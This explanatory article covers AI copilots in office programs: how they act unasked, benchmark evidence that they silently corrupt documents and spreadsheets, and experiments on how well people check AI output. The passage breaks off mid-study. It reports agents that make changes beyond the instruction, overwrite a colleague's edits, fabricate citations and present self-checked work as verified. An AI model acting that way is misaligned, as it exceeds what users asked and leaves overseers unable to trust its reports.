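# AI copilots in office software: how well workers check them and what happens to workers' skills

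## How office copilots work and when they act unasked

An office copilot is an AI assistant inside a word processor, spreadsheet, email or calendar program that can read and change the user's files. Microsoft's Copilot, one of the best known, works in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI offer competing products. Some copilots act only when the user types a request. Others finish the user's sentence, draft a reply before the user has opened the message, or work on a goal for weeks and contact the user when they need a decision.

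An office copilot is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, the model can only produce more text, so the vendor adds ordinary software that finds the emails and files relevant to a task, gives the model their contents, and turns certain parts of the model's output (such as "put 4.60 in cell B4") into changes in the file.

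Three ideas recur in research on such tools. *Oversight* is a person's practical ability to notice, judge and correct what the assistant does. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants instead of checking it. *Deskilling* is losing skills, or never acquiring them, because a tool does the work. The three are connected, at least in theory, because people who check less also practise less, which probably makes them worse at checking.

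It plausibly matters for all of this whether the assistant waits for a request. A worker who types an instruction has already formed some idea of the right result and can hold the output against it. A worker who opens a finished draft may have formed none. (That is an argument, not a finding. Microsoft's Today view and Autopilot, which prepare work unasked, date from 2026, so researchers have had little time to study them.)

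Suppose a catering firm buys 1,200 cartons of packaging a month at €4.00 each. On 10 January the supplier writes that cartons will cost €4.60 from 1 February. Somebody has to correct the firm's budget sheet, where a single price cell feeds the cost of all twelve months, and reply to the supplier. Both jobs are simple but easy to get wrong. Typing 4.60 over the old price also changes January's cost, which gives a yearly total of €66,240 instead of the correct €65,520. The extra €720 would be a silent error, meaning a mistake that triggers no warning and leaves the result looking finished and plausible. A polite reply "confirming" the new price would accept an increase that the firm might have wanted to argue about.

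### Four ways of acting

An assistant can get involved with that email in four ways. An action counts as unprompted if nobody asked for that particular action.

| Way of acting | What sets it off | Unprompted? | With the supplier's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested text | The user's own typing | Yes | The worker types "Thank you for" and grey letters offer "letting us know about the new price" |
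| Multi-step edit | One typed instruction | No | The worker asks for the new carton price in the budget; the assistant finds the email, edits the sheet and reports back |
| Work prepared in advance | New mail, a meeting, a deadline | Yes | The worker opens the day's overview and finds a finished reply to the supplier, ready to approve |
| Standing agent | A goal that the user set earlier | Yes, for each later act | Months ago the worker told the agent to keep purchasing on track; it picks up the email, edits the sheet, drafts the reply and asks for a decision |

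Suggested text is the oldest of these features. Gmail has offered it since 2018 as Smart Compose. Grey words appear ahead of the cursor, and the worker presses Tab to accept them. Each suggestion is short, and the worker reads it while writing, with the sentence still in mind.

The multi-step edit causes the most confusion because vendors call it "agentic", which suggests initiative, though it involves very little. Microsoft's *Get started editing with Copilot in Office* instructs users to open the program, pick "Edit with Copilot" from a menu, type a clear and detailed request, and then "sit back and watch". The edit is agentic because of the number of steps between the request and the result. When Microsoft launched the feature in September 2025, one of its sample requests asked Copilot to update the data table in a monthly report with the latest numbers from a named email, which is similar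 to the carton case.

Cowork, the part of Copilot for larger jobs, applies the same pattern to longer tasks. *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026) reprints a description by Jared Spataro, who runs marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, in which the user defines a task and Cowork runs it from end to end, returning, say, a customer briefing or a financial close package. By November, according to Microsoft's *Home* (2026), the company was rolling out a version that splits complex work among several subagents working in parallel and combines their output. A person still asks for the result, but a longer run involves more choices that nobody specified, such as which of two budget files to use or which month the price starts. The request is therefore a weaker safeguard for a financial close package than for a single cell.

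Copilot's Today view covers mail, calendar, Teams, meetings and Cowork tasks. Microsoft says it shows users what needs attention and prepares drafts and proposals for them to approve, with "no prompting required". Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, also mentions proposed schedule changes.

Microsoft's standing agent is called Autopilot. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘A new OS for work’* that users give it a name, a role and a goal, and that it runs in the cloud with its own identity, memory and workspace, even when the user is away. Sample goals in Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) include keeping a procurement process on track and sending a daily status email about a product launch.

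A standing agent is arguably prompted too, since somebody set its goal. This is a reasonable view of the daily status email, because the worker knows what will come and roughly when, and the goal is close to an ordinary scheduled instruction. It fits procurement much less well, because "Keep purchasing on track" doesn't include a decision about the particular supplier, price or reply, and the worker may have forgotten setting the goal by the time the email arrives.

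### From the supplier's email to a changed budget

All four follow roughly the same cycle. Something triggers the assistant, which retrieves material, plans and makes a change. The worker then sees some account of what happened and approves, corrects or undoes the change. Suggested text skips most of these stages and completes the cycle in a fraction of a second.

A copilot makes a requested edit when the worker presses Enter, while a standing agent acts in response to an outside event. Baeke (2026) gives the most concrete account of this in *Autopilots*, drawing on experience building a custom agent with Microsoft's tools. The custom agent is related to the personal Autopilot but is a separate product. It has its own mailbox, and Microsoft 365 pushes each message to it on arrival, so a supplier who writes at seven in the morning could have an answer before the office opens.

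Anyone in a Teams conversation can also mention a colleague's Autopilot by name and have it draft a decision document or book a meeting. Microsoft demonstrates this with a product launch. The agent then acts without a request from its own user, who may only find out afterwards.

The assistant next retrieves the information it needs. The supplier's message contains a product and a price, but the budget sheet, the purchase agreement and last year's correspondence are stored elsewhere. Microsoft calls its retrieval layer Work IQ. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) reports that, across all customers, Microsoft 365 takes in 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion new files a week. Spataro also writes that Work IQ solves the problem of picking out what matters for the task at hand. As a marketing chief, Spataro has an interest in making that claim, but the post identifies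 the right problem. If the purchase agreement fixes the carton price until June and retrieval misses it, the budget and the reply will both be wrong, even if the assistant carries out every later step correctly.

Users and administrators have some influence over what Copilot finds. According to Microsoft, Copilot's Projects feature, which groups related chats and tasks, draws first on sources the user has added to the project and then on the user's wider work data. Administrators can also mark up to 100 sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, as authoritative, and Microsoft says in its November 2026 release notes that Copilot's search will rank those sites higher. A firm that keeps its signed agreements on such a site makes Copilot more likely to find them.

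Permissions limit what an agent can do. Baeke's agent could not read mail until an administrator had consented to that specific permission. Even then, it could not see any team's documents until its manager gave it access to particular sites. Every custom agent has a human manager. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't prevent mistakes in the material it is allowed to use, including the budget sheet it needs for its job.

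Then the model works out a series of steps: open the sheet, find the price, change it, look at the totals, write the reply. Microsoft said at the launch that Copilot in Excel chooses the formulas, evaluates its own results, fixes problems and repeats until the outcome is "verified". But this process can't guarantee a correct result. Microsoft reported that day that Copilot scored 57.2% on a set of spreadsheet tasks, with an older generation of models. Self-checking is good at finding a formula that returns an error, but it can miss mistakes like the one in the carton budget, where January is wrong even though every formula works and the new price matches the email.

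Finally, the assistant makes the change. The reply sits in a drafts folder and affects nobody until someone sends it. But the budget is a workbook, and Copilot now creates and updates ordinary workbooks that are live for the whole team, according to Spataro's description, which Gibson reprints. This is convenient, and it also means a colleague with the budget open can read €66,240 and act on it before the responsible worker has looked at it.

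### What the worker sees, and what needs approval

The review display is whatever the software shows a worker about what the assistant did. For a requested edit in Excel, it is mostly a written reply in the chat panel beside the sheet. At the 2025 launch, that reply summarized the findings and the validation steps Copilot had taken. Since early November 2026, it has also included links. According to Microsoft's release notes, clicking a link takes the user straight to the new or changed sheet, table, range or chart, which users previously had to find in the workbook themselves.

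The links are an improvement, and they arrived more than a year after the first version of the feature that made the edits. But they would not reveal the error in the carton budget. A click leads to the price cell, which contains 4.60, the figure the supplier wrote. The error appears in January's cost, a cell that Copilot never edited and that changed only because its formula depends on the price. Microsoft's description of the links does not mention such indirect changes. The written summary is not independent evidence either, because the same assistant produces it. If the model has misread the email, the summary will probably repeat the mistake.

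An assistant that prepares work in advance presents it to the worker as a queue. At Ignite, Microsoft's November conference, presenters showed an Autopilot named Sebastian that had prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and put them in an editable list for review. The blogger rquickenden (2026), who describes the demonstration in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, concludes that the human has not disappeared from the process. That is formally right, but the approvals look the same whether the worker spends half a minute on each reply, which takes twenty minutes in total, or five seconds, which takes a little over three minutes.

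A standing agent also brings individual decisions to the user. Autopilot flags items that need the user's input and lists the available actions. Microsoft's examples are a delivery approval and a supplier purchase order with a deadline. For the carton email, such an agent might show a card with buttons to accept the price, reject it or ask for a call. This card would put the commercial decision back in front of a person, which a fluent draft reply does not. Much depends on which options the card leaves out, and the one that matters here is "check the agreement first".

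Microsoft describes several points at which Autopilot stops for a human:

- When a user sets up an Autopilot, it maps the user's commitments, collaborators and work patterns, proposes a plan, and starts once the user approves.
- When it files an expense report, it collects the receipts from the inbox and enters the items in a web form, then checks with the user before submitting.
- When it prepares replies, as in the Ignite demonstration, they wait in the queue.

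Plan approval happens once, before there is any output to judge, and covers acts that may come weeks later. The other stopping points concern something about to leave the worker's hands, such as a message or a form. Microsoft's examples don't include an edit to an internal spreadsheet, so it is unclear whether Autopilot would ask before changing the carton price or mention it afterwards. For edits that a user has requested, Thurrott's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Add New Agentic AI Features for Paid Copilot* describes users as still in control of which changes to apply, and adds that Microsoft was working on making changes easier to preview.

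Administrators can change these stopping points. In the Microsoft 365 admin center they decide who gets an Autopilot, whether its sessions run only in the cloud or also on company-managed devices, and whether its actions "auto-approve". The auto-approve setting may be the most consequential in the product, but Microsoft's announcement does not list the actions it covers. Workers would lose little oversight if it covers only routine reading and filing, but if it covers sending mail, a worker who believes that every reply waits for a click could be mistaken because of an administrator's choice. The same admin pages report adoption, spending, session trends, the most popular tools, the most active groups and the top AI models, but not errors or how often users change a draft before approving it. An organization that relies on these figures will therefore learn very little about how well users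 check the agents' work.

If approval fails or was never requested, the remaining safeguard is to undo the action. In the budget example, one person has to notice the €720, and the repair then takes a minute. Undo works badly once something has been sent. For example, a supplier who has written acceptance of the new price has no reason to agree to cancel it.

### From requested edits to standing agents in fourteen months

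On 29 September 2025, Microsoft launched Agent Mode, which makes multi-step edits, in the web versions of Excel and Word. The company called this way of working "vibe working", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes the program they want and an AI writes the code. At first, only members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program, could use Agent Mode.

In April 2026, Agent Mode became the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for people with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence or a consumer subscription. Sumit Chauhan, who heads the Office product group, said in a statement quoted by Thurrott that models had become better at making multi-step edits without departing from what the user wanted. Microsoft has since dropped the name Agent Mode and now treats the feature as ordinary editing with Copilot. The change of default matters more than the change of name, because users no longer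 have to seek out an assistant that can rewrite their spreadsheets; anyone with an eligible subscription gets it on opening the Copilot panel.

Microsoft (2026) then announced Scout, an "always-on personal agent", on 2 June. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* contrasted it with earlier workplace assistants, which had mostly waited for a prompt. Scout grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on a person's behalf, according to a GeekWire report that Constantin cites. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive, said that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

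On 25 September Microsoft renamed Scout as Autopilot and presented it as part of a new Copilot app. The app also includes Home, a starting page that holds chat, Cowork and the Today view, and Code, a tool for building small programs from a description. According to Millward, the schedule that month was to begin a private preview of Autopilot at the end of September and one of Today in October. At Ignite on 17 November, Spataro announced that Home was generally available and that Autopilot was beginning to roll out to Frontier customers. The Today view, though part of Home, stayed in private preview in the Copilot app and in Outlook.

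In early December 2026, the features differ greatly in reach. Requested edits are on by default for paying customers. Only early-access customers have Today and Autopilot. Autopilot also costs extra, and an organization has to switch on usage-based billing, which rquickenden stresses is separate from the $30 Copilot licence. Apart from suggested text, most workers who have had Copilot's output to check so far had asked for it. Studies in which people request something from an AI and then review it therefore match current office practice fairly well, but they are a poorer match for the features Microsoft is trying to sell next.

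### Rival assistants and figures on use

Other companies offer a similar range of features. Google puts its Gemini assistant in a side panel in Docs, Sheets and Gmail, alongside the older suggestions that appear as the user types. Anthropic's Claude works inside Excel as an add-in. The underlying models do little to distinguish the products, since Copilot runs on its competitors' models. According to Microsoft's support page, Anthropic's models power editing in the Office programs, and Spataro writes that employees can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic if their organization allows it. The differences that matter for oversight are in the software around the model, which determines what triggers it, what it can access, and when it stops to ask the user.

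OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that rquickenden compares directly to Autopilot. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse…* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, and that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through whatever accounts the user connects. Microsoft gives its agents a separate identity in the company's directory. Baeke lists the advantages of this for custom agents: the agent writes from its own account, an administrator can see exactly what it can access, and its activity appears in a central console. If such an agent accepted the carton price by mistake, the firm could at least establish quickly that no employee had written the message, which could take longer with an agent that works through a worker's own mailbox.

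Few figures on use are available. According to Thurrott, Microsoft reported that in tests of the multi-step edits with selected customers, tries per user per week rose by more than 50% in Word and Excel, and user retention rose by 30% across Excel and PowerPoint. No starting level is given, so a 50% rise could mean going from two tries a week to three, or from twenty to thirty. Microsoft also chose the customers, and the figures measure how often people used the tool, which could rise because it worked well or because people had to repeat their requests.

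Chris Regan, whose New Jersey firm sells and manages Microsoft products, told Millward that most of its customers still stay within the computing allowance that comes with their licences. But a few people he would never have expected to be heavy users go through their monthly quota in about a week and ask for more. If that is typical, use of these agents is very uneven, and averages per user will hide the people who have the most AI output to check.

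## What goes wrong when AI edits documents and spreadsheets

The carton budget goes wrong by €720 when the assistant types the new price over the old one. A worker who reviews an edited file has to look for other kinds of mistake as well, and all of them could turn up in the same small job:

- Figures change. The reply to the supplier mentions 12,000 cartons a month, while the agreement has 1,200.
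- Passages disappear. The worker asks for a shorter version of the purchase agreement, and the sentence that fixes the price until June goes out with the padding.
- The assistant invents something, such as a volume discount that the supplier never offered.
- A formula covers the wrong cells. If the yearly total adds up only February to December, it comes to €60,720, which looks no less believable than €65,520.
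- The assistant assumes something without mentioning it. Perhaps the supplier quotes prices before tax and the budget records them after tax. Every figure then matches its source, and the budget is still wrong.

Some failures are obvious, such as a file that won't open or a cell that shows #REF! because its formula points at a row that no longer exists. The five kinds above are usually silent errors, but some are harder to find than others. A reviewer who compares the reply with the agreement will see the 12,000. To find a missing sentence, the reviewer has to go back to the old version. Comparing versions won't reveal a tax assumption that appears in neither.

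AI can change more than the worker wanted, even when the request is narrow. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise essays that people had written in 2021. In the condition where the models were told to make only grammar edits, they still changed the meaning significantly, while human revisions of the same essays produced smaller and more varied shifts. The prompts also contained experts' feedback on each essay, which may have led the models to make larger changes. Part of the comparison relies on embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers and can show that the meaning changed, but not whether the writer would object.

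An edit can also erase a colleague's work. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reads a file, a co-author revises one section while the agent is working, and the agent then writes back the full contents it read earlier. The co-author's revision is lost, even though the requested change is there and the document compiles without errors. A copilot could do the same in Excel if it saves by replacing the whole file. If it changes only one cell of a live workbook, the other cells are unaffected.

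### Why spreadsheets hide mistakes

A spreadsheet cell displays a value and shows the formula behind it only when someone selects the cell. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, point out that formulas contain assumptions about sources and dependencies that are invisible in the grid. In ordinary software, the code is separate from the running program, and a reviewer can read it to understand what the program does. In a spreadsheet, the agent's decisions go straight into cells that the worker owns and is responsible for. In their preliminary study of an experimental Excel assistant, four of the eight participants complained that they couldn't see the logic behind the values. They could click on a cell to find it, but this was impractical across a large range.

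Suppose the assistant gets the carton total right but replaces the formula in the total cell with the plain number 65,520. The sheet looks correct. The supplier then raises the price to €5.00 from July, and somebody enters the new price for those months. The total should rise to €68,400 but stays at €65,520, which is €2,880 too low. By then several months have passed since the edit, and nobody has much reason to connect the mistake with the copilot.

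Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DocOps*, tested AI agents on office files and found plausible static values in cells that should have contained formulas. Sabouri and colleagues also cite earlier research in which up to 27% of agents' failures involved hidden damage in results that looked correct. That figure is a maximum share of failures, not of all tasks, so workers can't use it to estimate how likely a given spreadsheet is to contain such an error.

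### What survives twenty edits

Microsoft researchers built DELEGATE-52 to measure how much of a document stays intact when a worker repeatedly hands it to a model without checking it in between. The test has 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a document, some irrelevant files and five to ten editing jobs. The researchers tested 19 models.

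Researchers normally judge an edit by comparing it with a correct version, but preparing one for every job would be very expensive. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by using only edits that have an exact inverse. For instance, a model receives a ledger and an instruction to split it into one file per expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them into a single ledger in the original order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. When an edit would destroy information, such as the order of the entries, the instruction also requires the model to record that information in a separate file.

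A program written for that type of document then splits both versions into their parts, such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients, and calculates a reconstruction score, which measures how much of the original remains intact. Differences in layout alone have little effect on the score. Each round trip takes two interactions. The main experiment ran ten round trips in a row, each starting from the previous one's output, for a total of 20 interactions.

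By the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average. Gemini scored highest, at 80.9%. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, and the November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7%.

"Lost" content here includes both content that was deleted and content that is still present but wrong. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage with the weakest models, but only 22–27% with the two Claude 4.6 models. The better models do less damage, but a larger share of it is the kind a reviewer is likely to miss, because a few wrong amounts in a ledger with the right number of entries are harder to notice than a document that has shrunk by half.

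The average loss of a quarter was spread unevenly. Many documents came through with only minor damage, while others lost a large part in a single round trip. The researchers counted a critical failure whenever the score fell by at least ten points in one round trip, and these failures account for roughly 80% or more of the total damage. After 20 interactions, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had included at least one, compared with 38% of Gemini's. Because much of the damage happens suddenly, a worker who has seen five clean edits in a row has less reason to trust the sixth than it might seem.

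The researchers varied several conditions, and the results for GPT 5.4 are below. Document length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process (1,000 tokens make about 750 English words).

| Condition | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main setup: no tools, irrelevant files present | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| With tools for running code and handling files | 89.2% | 68.3% |
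| Without irrelevant files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Short documents, about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Long documents, about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

(The last two rows come from a separate experiment in five fields, without irrelevant files, so they are comparable with each other but not strictly with the rest.)

Tools made the results slightly worse for all four models that the researchers tested with them, which is surprising because a short script can sort a table without changing its values. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 points after ten, so a short trial can easily miss the effect of such files. This matters for office copilots because they search a firm's mail and files and will often retrieve material irrelevant to the job.

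Length had the largest effect. A 10,000-token document is around 7,500 words, which is not unusual for a contract or an annual report. A firm that tests a copilot on a one-page memo will probably overestimate how well it handles a long contract.

### Why the losses don't simply multiply

The best model kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip. If each later round trip had kept the same share of what was left, about 72% would have remained after ten (0.968^10). The model instead kept 80.9%, losing 3.2% in the first round trip and an average of about 2% in each of the next nine.

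The same calculation is much less accurate for GPT 5.4. The model kept 94.3% after one round trip, which implies about 5% after fifty, but it scored 58.7% when the researchers ran all fifty. The score was still falling at that point.

One reason is that many jobs repeat, since each environment has five to ten editing jobs and the test runs for ten round trips. A repeated job does little new damage. In a comparison across 50 fields, GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1% when it repeated one edit and its inverse, but at 66.9% when the jobs varied.

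Averaging can also produce a gap, even if the rate of loss in each document stays constant. Suppose four of five documents come through every round trip untouched, and the fifth loses 16% of what remains each time. The average score is 96.8% after one round trip. After ten, the fifth document is down to about 17%, but the average is still 83.5%, which is higher than the best model's actual score. The uneven spread of critical failures suggests that averaging contributes to the gap, but doesn't show how much.

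The gap shows that the loss per edit is not constant and independent of earlier edits, so the damage from one trial edit can't be multiplied out to predict the damage from many. It doesn't show that the models grew more careful or repaired their earlier mistakes, because each instruction ran in a fresh session and a model had no experience of the document to draw on. The slowdown is only mildly reassuring for office work, since people rarely ask for the same edit and its reverse ten times over. Varied jobs, which are more realistic, did the most damage.

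### How far the 25% applies to office copilots

DELEGATE-52 simulates work with no person to check the document between steps, ask for corrections or clarify instructions. A worker who opened the file after each edit would presumably catch some of the critical failures, at least those that delete half a page. The files are also simpler than those in an office. Jiang and colleagues list formats such as Markdown, CSV and plain text, rather than native Word and Excel files with styles, linked sheets and live formulas.

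The method can overstate or understate the damage. Half of the interactions only undo the other half, and the score doesn't separate damage done by the original edits from damage done while undoing them. A worker who needs only the original edits would probably see less damage than the score implies, but how much less is unknown. Some scores are probably too high, however, because a model that does only part of a job has less to undo. In a sample of 12,409 steps, an AI judge classified 16.7% as only partly carried out.

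Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by members of the research team, describes the test as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of task success or user outcomes. It adds that the tool setup was simplified and that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised software. Microsoft sells such systems, and the follow-up gives no figures for how much they help. It reports that models lost less than 1% on average when the files were Python programs, but most office documents have nothing comparable to a programming language's strict syntax.

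The argument about better software is still plausible, and DocOps offers some support for it. GPT-5.5 completed 13.8% of DocOps tasks when limited to a fixed set of document commands. It completed 67.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it could write and run its own scripts and had written guidance on each file type. If the software around a model can make that much difference, the finding that basic tools don't help doesn't settle whether better tools would. But DocOps measures whether an agent completes one task, not what happens to a document over twenty successive tasks.

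The biggest limitation may be that the scores are old. OpenAI's models went from 14.7% to 71.5% on DELEGATE-52 in 16 months, and the newest of the 19 models dates from spring 2026. The 25% figure describes that generation, and the models in office copilots today would probably do better. The pattern of damage is likely to hold for longer than that figure. It consists of rare large failures, more trouble with long documents, and errors that leave the content in place.

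### Newer tests on Word and Excel files

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents, including some built on newer models, on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. In 546 of the tasks, the agent had to make a single change, such as setting a word in bold. The other 96 combined several changes, such as inserting a chart and then labelling its columns. A program opened each result in Word and read the properties of its objects to confirm the change and check that specified surrounding material was intact. This allowed it to tell a real numbered list from a paragraph in which the agent had typed "1." and "2." by hand. Like the typed carton total, a typed list looks right at first, but its numbers don't update when somebody adds an item.

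Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed 87.1% of the tasks with the model Claude Opus 5, while three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8%. The gap was larger on the combined tasks, at 84.4% against 69.4%. The other seven agents passed between 44.5% and 66.7% overall. The best agent therefore made fewer mistakes than those three people when following explicit formatting instructions in Word, so an error a reviewer finds in its work might also have occurred if a person had done the job by hand. But three people is a very small sample, and the tasks cover Word's commands broadly rather than reflecting how often people use them, which puts people who have never needed the rarer commands at a disadvantage.

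A pass rate is also a poor measure of silent errors, because an agent can fail by delivering nothing. Opus 5 failed 83 tasks. In 24 it produced no document, which any user would notice, and in the other 59, about 9% of all tasks, it delivered a valid document with something wrong in it. GPT-5.6 failed a third of the tasks, but in more than half of those the file was missing or wouldn't open. In about 15% of all tasks, it delivered a usable but incorrect document. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed only 56.5%, and nearly all its failures were missing files. It would be frustrating to use, but it would leave fewer hidden mistakes in the documents it did deliver.

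Most of the 59 cases were small. In 39%, the right object had a wrong setting, such as footnotes numbered in the wrong style, and in 34% the structure of the file differed from what Word would have produced. Four cases had wrong content, four had a change in the wrong place and one had a change that nobody had requested. Some were harmless, such as an invisible character in a formula that prints correctly. These proportions come from short, artificial documents with precise instructions, so the agent had little room to make unstated assumptions. Park and colleagues warn against treating the scores as the accuracy to expect on real documents.

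DocOps, from July 2026, comes closer to longer office jobs. Its 210 tasks use Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files and have four levels: a single edit, several edits in one file, a whole workflow in one file, and a workflow that draws on several files. A program checks each finished file for the requested changes, for working formulas and structure, and for damage to parts the agent should have left alone. A human expert reviewed 128 of the program's verdicts and agreed with 122. The best agent, the GPT-5.5 setup already mentioned, passed 67.1% of the tasks.

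Pass rates fell most steeply for Excel. On single edits, agents did better with Excel than with any other file type. With several edits in one workbook, the average pass rate was 43.3%, and on whole workflows it fell to 5.8%, the lowest of the four types. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the dependencies within a workbook, where one local error can spread through formulas and references. PDF pages are more self-contained, and the pass rate on PDF workflows was 23.3%.

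The 5.8% is an average across a dozen models, some of them small, and every tool setup, including the one in which even GPT-5.5 failed most tasks, so it doesn't show how often a good copilot succeeds. GPT-5.5's own results are more useful, although they also average good and bad setups. It passed 72.5% of the single edits and 23.7% of the workflows across several files. A financial close package, the kind of job Microsoft advertises for Cowork, is at the difficult end of that range.

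Agents in the failed runs most often went wrong by accepting a plausible-looking file without checking what mattered for the task, such as whether a cell contained a formula.

All three tests deal with files, so their percentages don't apply to summaries of emails or meetings. A summary leaves things out on purpose, so an evaluator first has to decide which omissions count as errors. For example, "The supplier is raising carton prices to €4.60" is a correct summary of the email of 10 January, but it fails a colleague who needs to know that the increase starts in February.

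## How well people check AI output

When the carton budget comes back from the copilot, the worker has to do several things in a row to find and repair the €720 error:

1. Notice the change. The new price is easy to see, the rise in January's cost (from €4,800 to €5,520) much less so.
2. Decide to check it.
3. Choose a test that could reveal the error. Comparing the price cell with the supplier's email can't. Comparing January's cost with the old version of the sheet can.
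4. Recognise the error. The worker sees €5,520 for January and has to realise that the new price only starts in February.
5. Correct it without disturbing the other eleven months.

An error stays in the work if the worker fails at any of the five steps. A worker who succeeded at each step 90% of the time would fix only 59% of errors (0.9^5). In practice, some steps are harder than others, and few studies cover all five. For example, an experiment that shows people a figure and asks whether it is right doesn't test whether they would have noticed it or decided to check it on their own.

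### Detection rate and false-flag rate

The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches. It means little without the false-flag rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Suppose a copilot copies 100 figures from invoices into a spreadsheet and gets ten of them wrong:

| | Figure is wrong (10) | Figure is right (90) |
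|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 6 | 9 |
| Reviewer approves it | 4 | 81 |

The detection rate is 6/10, or 60%, and the false-flag rate is 9/90, or 10%. The reviewer judged 87 of the 100 figures correctly, fewer than the 90 they would have gotten right by approving all 100 unread. When errors are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how people treat correct output. False flags also waste time, because nine of the fifteen flags here send somebody looking for a mistake that doesn't exist.

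### Checking figures against a source

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers in the United States do a job much like checking a copilot's data entry. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, labelled as an AI's suggestion, and participants were asked whether it was correct. The rules for a valid figure were at the bottom of every screen. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand to control the errors, which they modelled on mistakes that language models make in this task.

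To test whether early impressions mattered, the researchers made the suggestions for the first three tables either all correct or all wrong. They scored only the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

| Suggested figure | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Copied from the wrong cell (another year or category) | about 77% |
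| Wrong under the rules for a valid figure | 31% |
| Correct, but only someone who knew the rules could tell | 21% |

Comparing the suggestion with the table is enough to find a confused digit or a value from the wrong cell. When the answer depended on the rules, participants did worse than chance. They accepted most of the invalid figures, and 79% of them flagged a correct figure as wrong. That figure came from a BlackBerry report and depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Participants looked at the right information and misjudged it, rather than accepting every suggestion by default, so it isn't clear that more diligence would have helped.

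The 31% needs some caution. With four errors of four kinds among the scored tables, each rate probably rests on a single table, and another rule might have been much easier. The same assumption gives a rough false-flag rate, however. Overall accuracy was about 67%, which is only possible if participants wrongly flagged around one in ten of the other two correct figures. (Flagging everything would have scored 57%.)

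Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they flagged a figure. They flagged fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false flags. They were slightly more accurate in the raw data, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work apparently made people less willing to flag figures but no less accurate overall. Whether this helps a firm depends on whether missed errors do it more harm than false flags.

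Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a short questionnaire about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics flagged more correct figures as wrong, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall.

Sceptics may not be more accurate reviewers in other settings, because more than half of the scored figures in this experiment were wrong, which favours suspicious reviewers. If scepticism added five percentage points to both the detection rate and the false-flag rate, accuracy would rise by 0.7 points in this experiment but fall by four points on the invoices above, of which only a tenth are wrong. A sceptical reviewer would still let fewer errors through, which may be what the firm cares about.

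A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. It was only £0.75 and went only to the top 10% of participants, so this is weak evidence about whether larger or more attainable rewards would work. The quality of the first three suggestions also made no difference.

In April 2026, the *Harvard Data Science Review* published the journal version of *Bias in the Loop* (2026). Its abstract reports the same sample size and main findings as the preprint's, in milder words. The preprint's abstract attributed "dangerous overreliance" to people who favour automation, whereas the journal's says they "more often accepted incorrect AI suggestions". Both abstracts mention that people who had to type a value accepted more errors but omit that these people also raised fewer false flags, so someone who reads only the abstract will think the typing requirement did more harm than it did.

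The participants were told to judge every figure and had the source on the same screen, so they probably caught more simple errors than an office worker skimming a finished workbook would. But they were not accountants, and a reviewer who knows the rules of the job should do better than 31%. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes on their own.

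### Overseeing an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use copilots to carry out whole jobs, where the output doesn't arrive one figure at a time. The study began with interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, who said that how much they checked depended on the stakes and the time available. Some had deliberately cut back on checking. Others realised only afterwards that they had barely looked, including one who noticed when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

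The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent.

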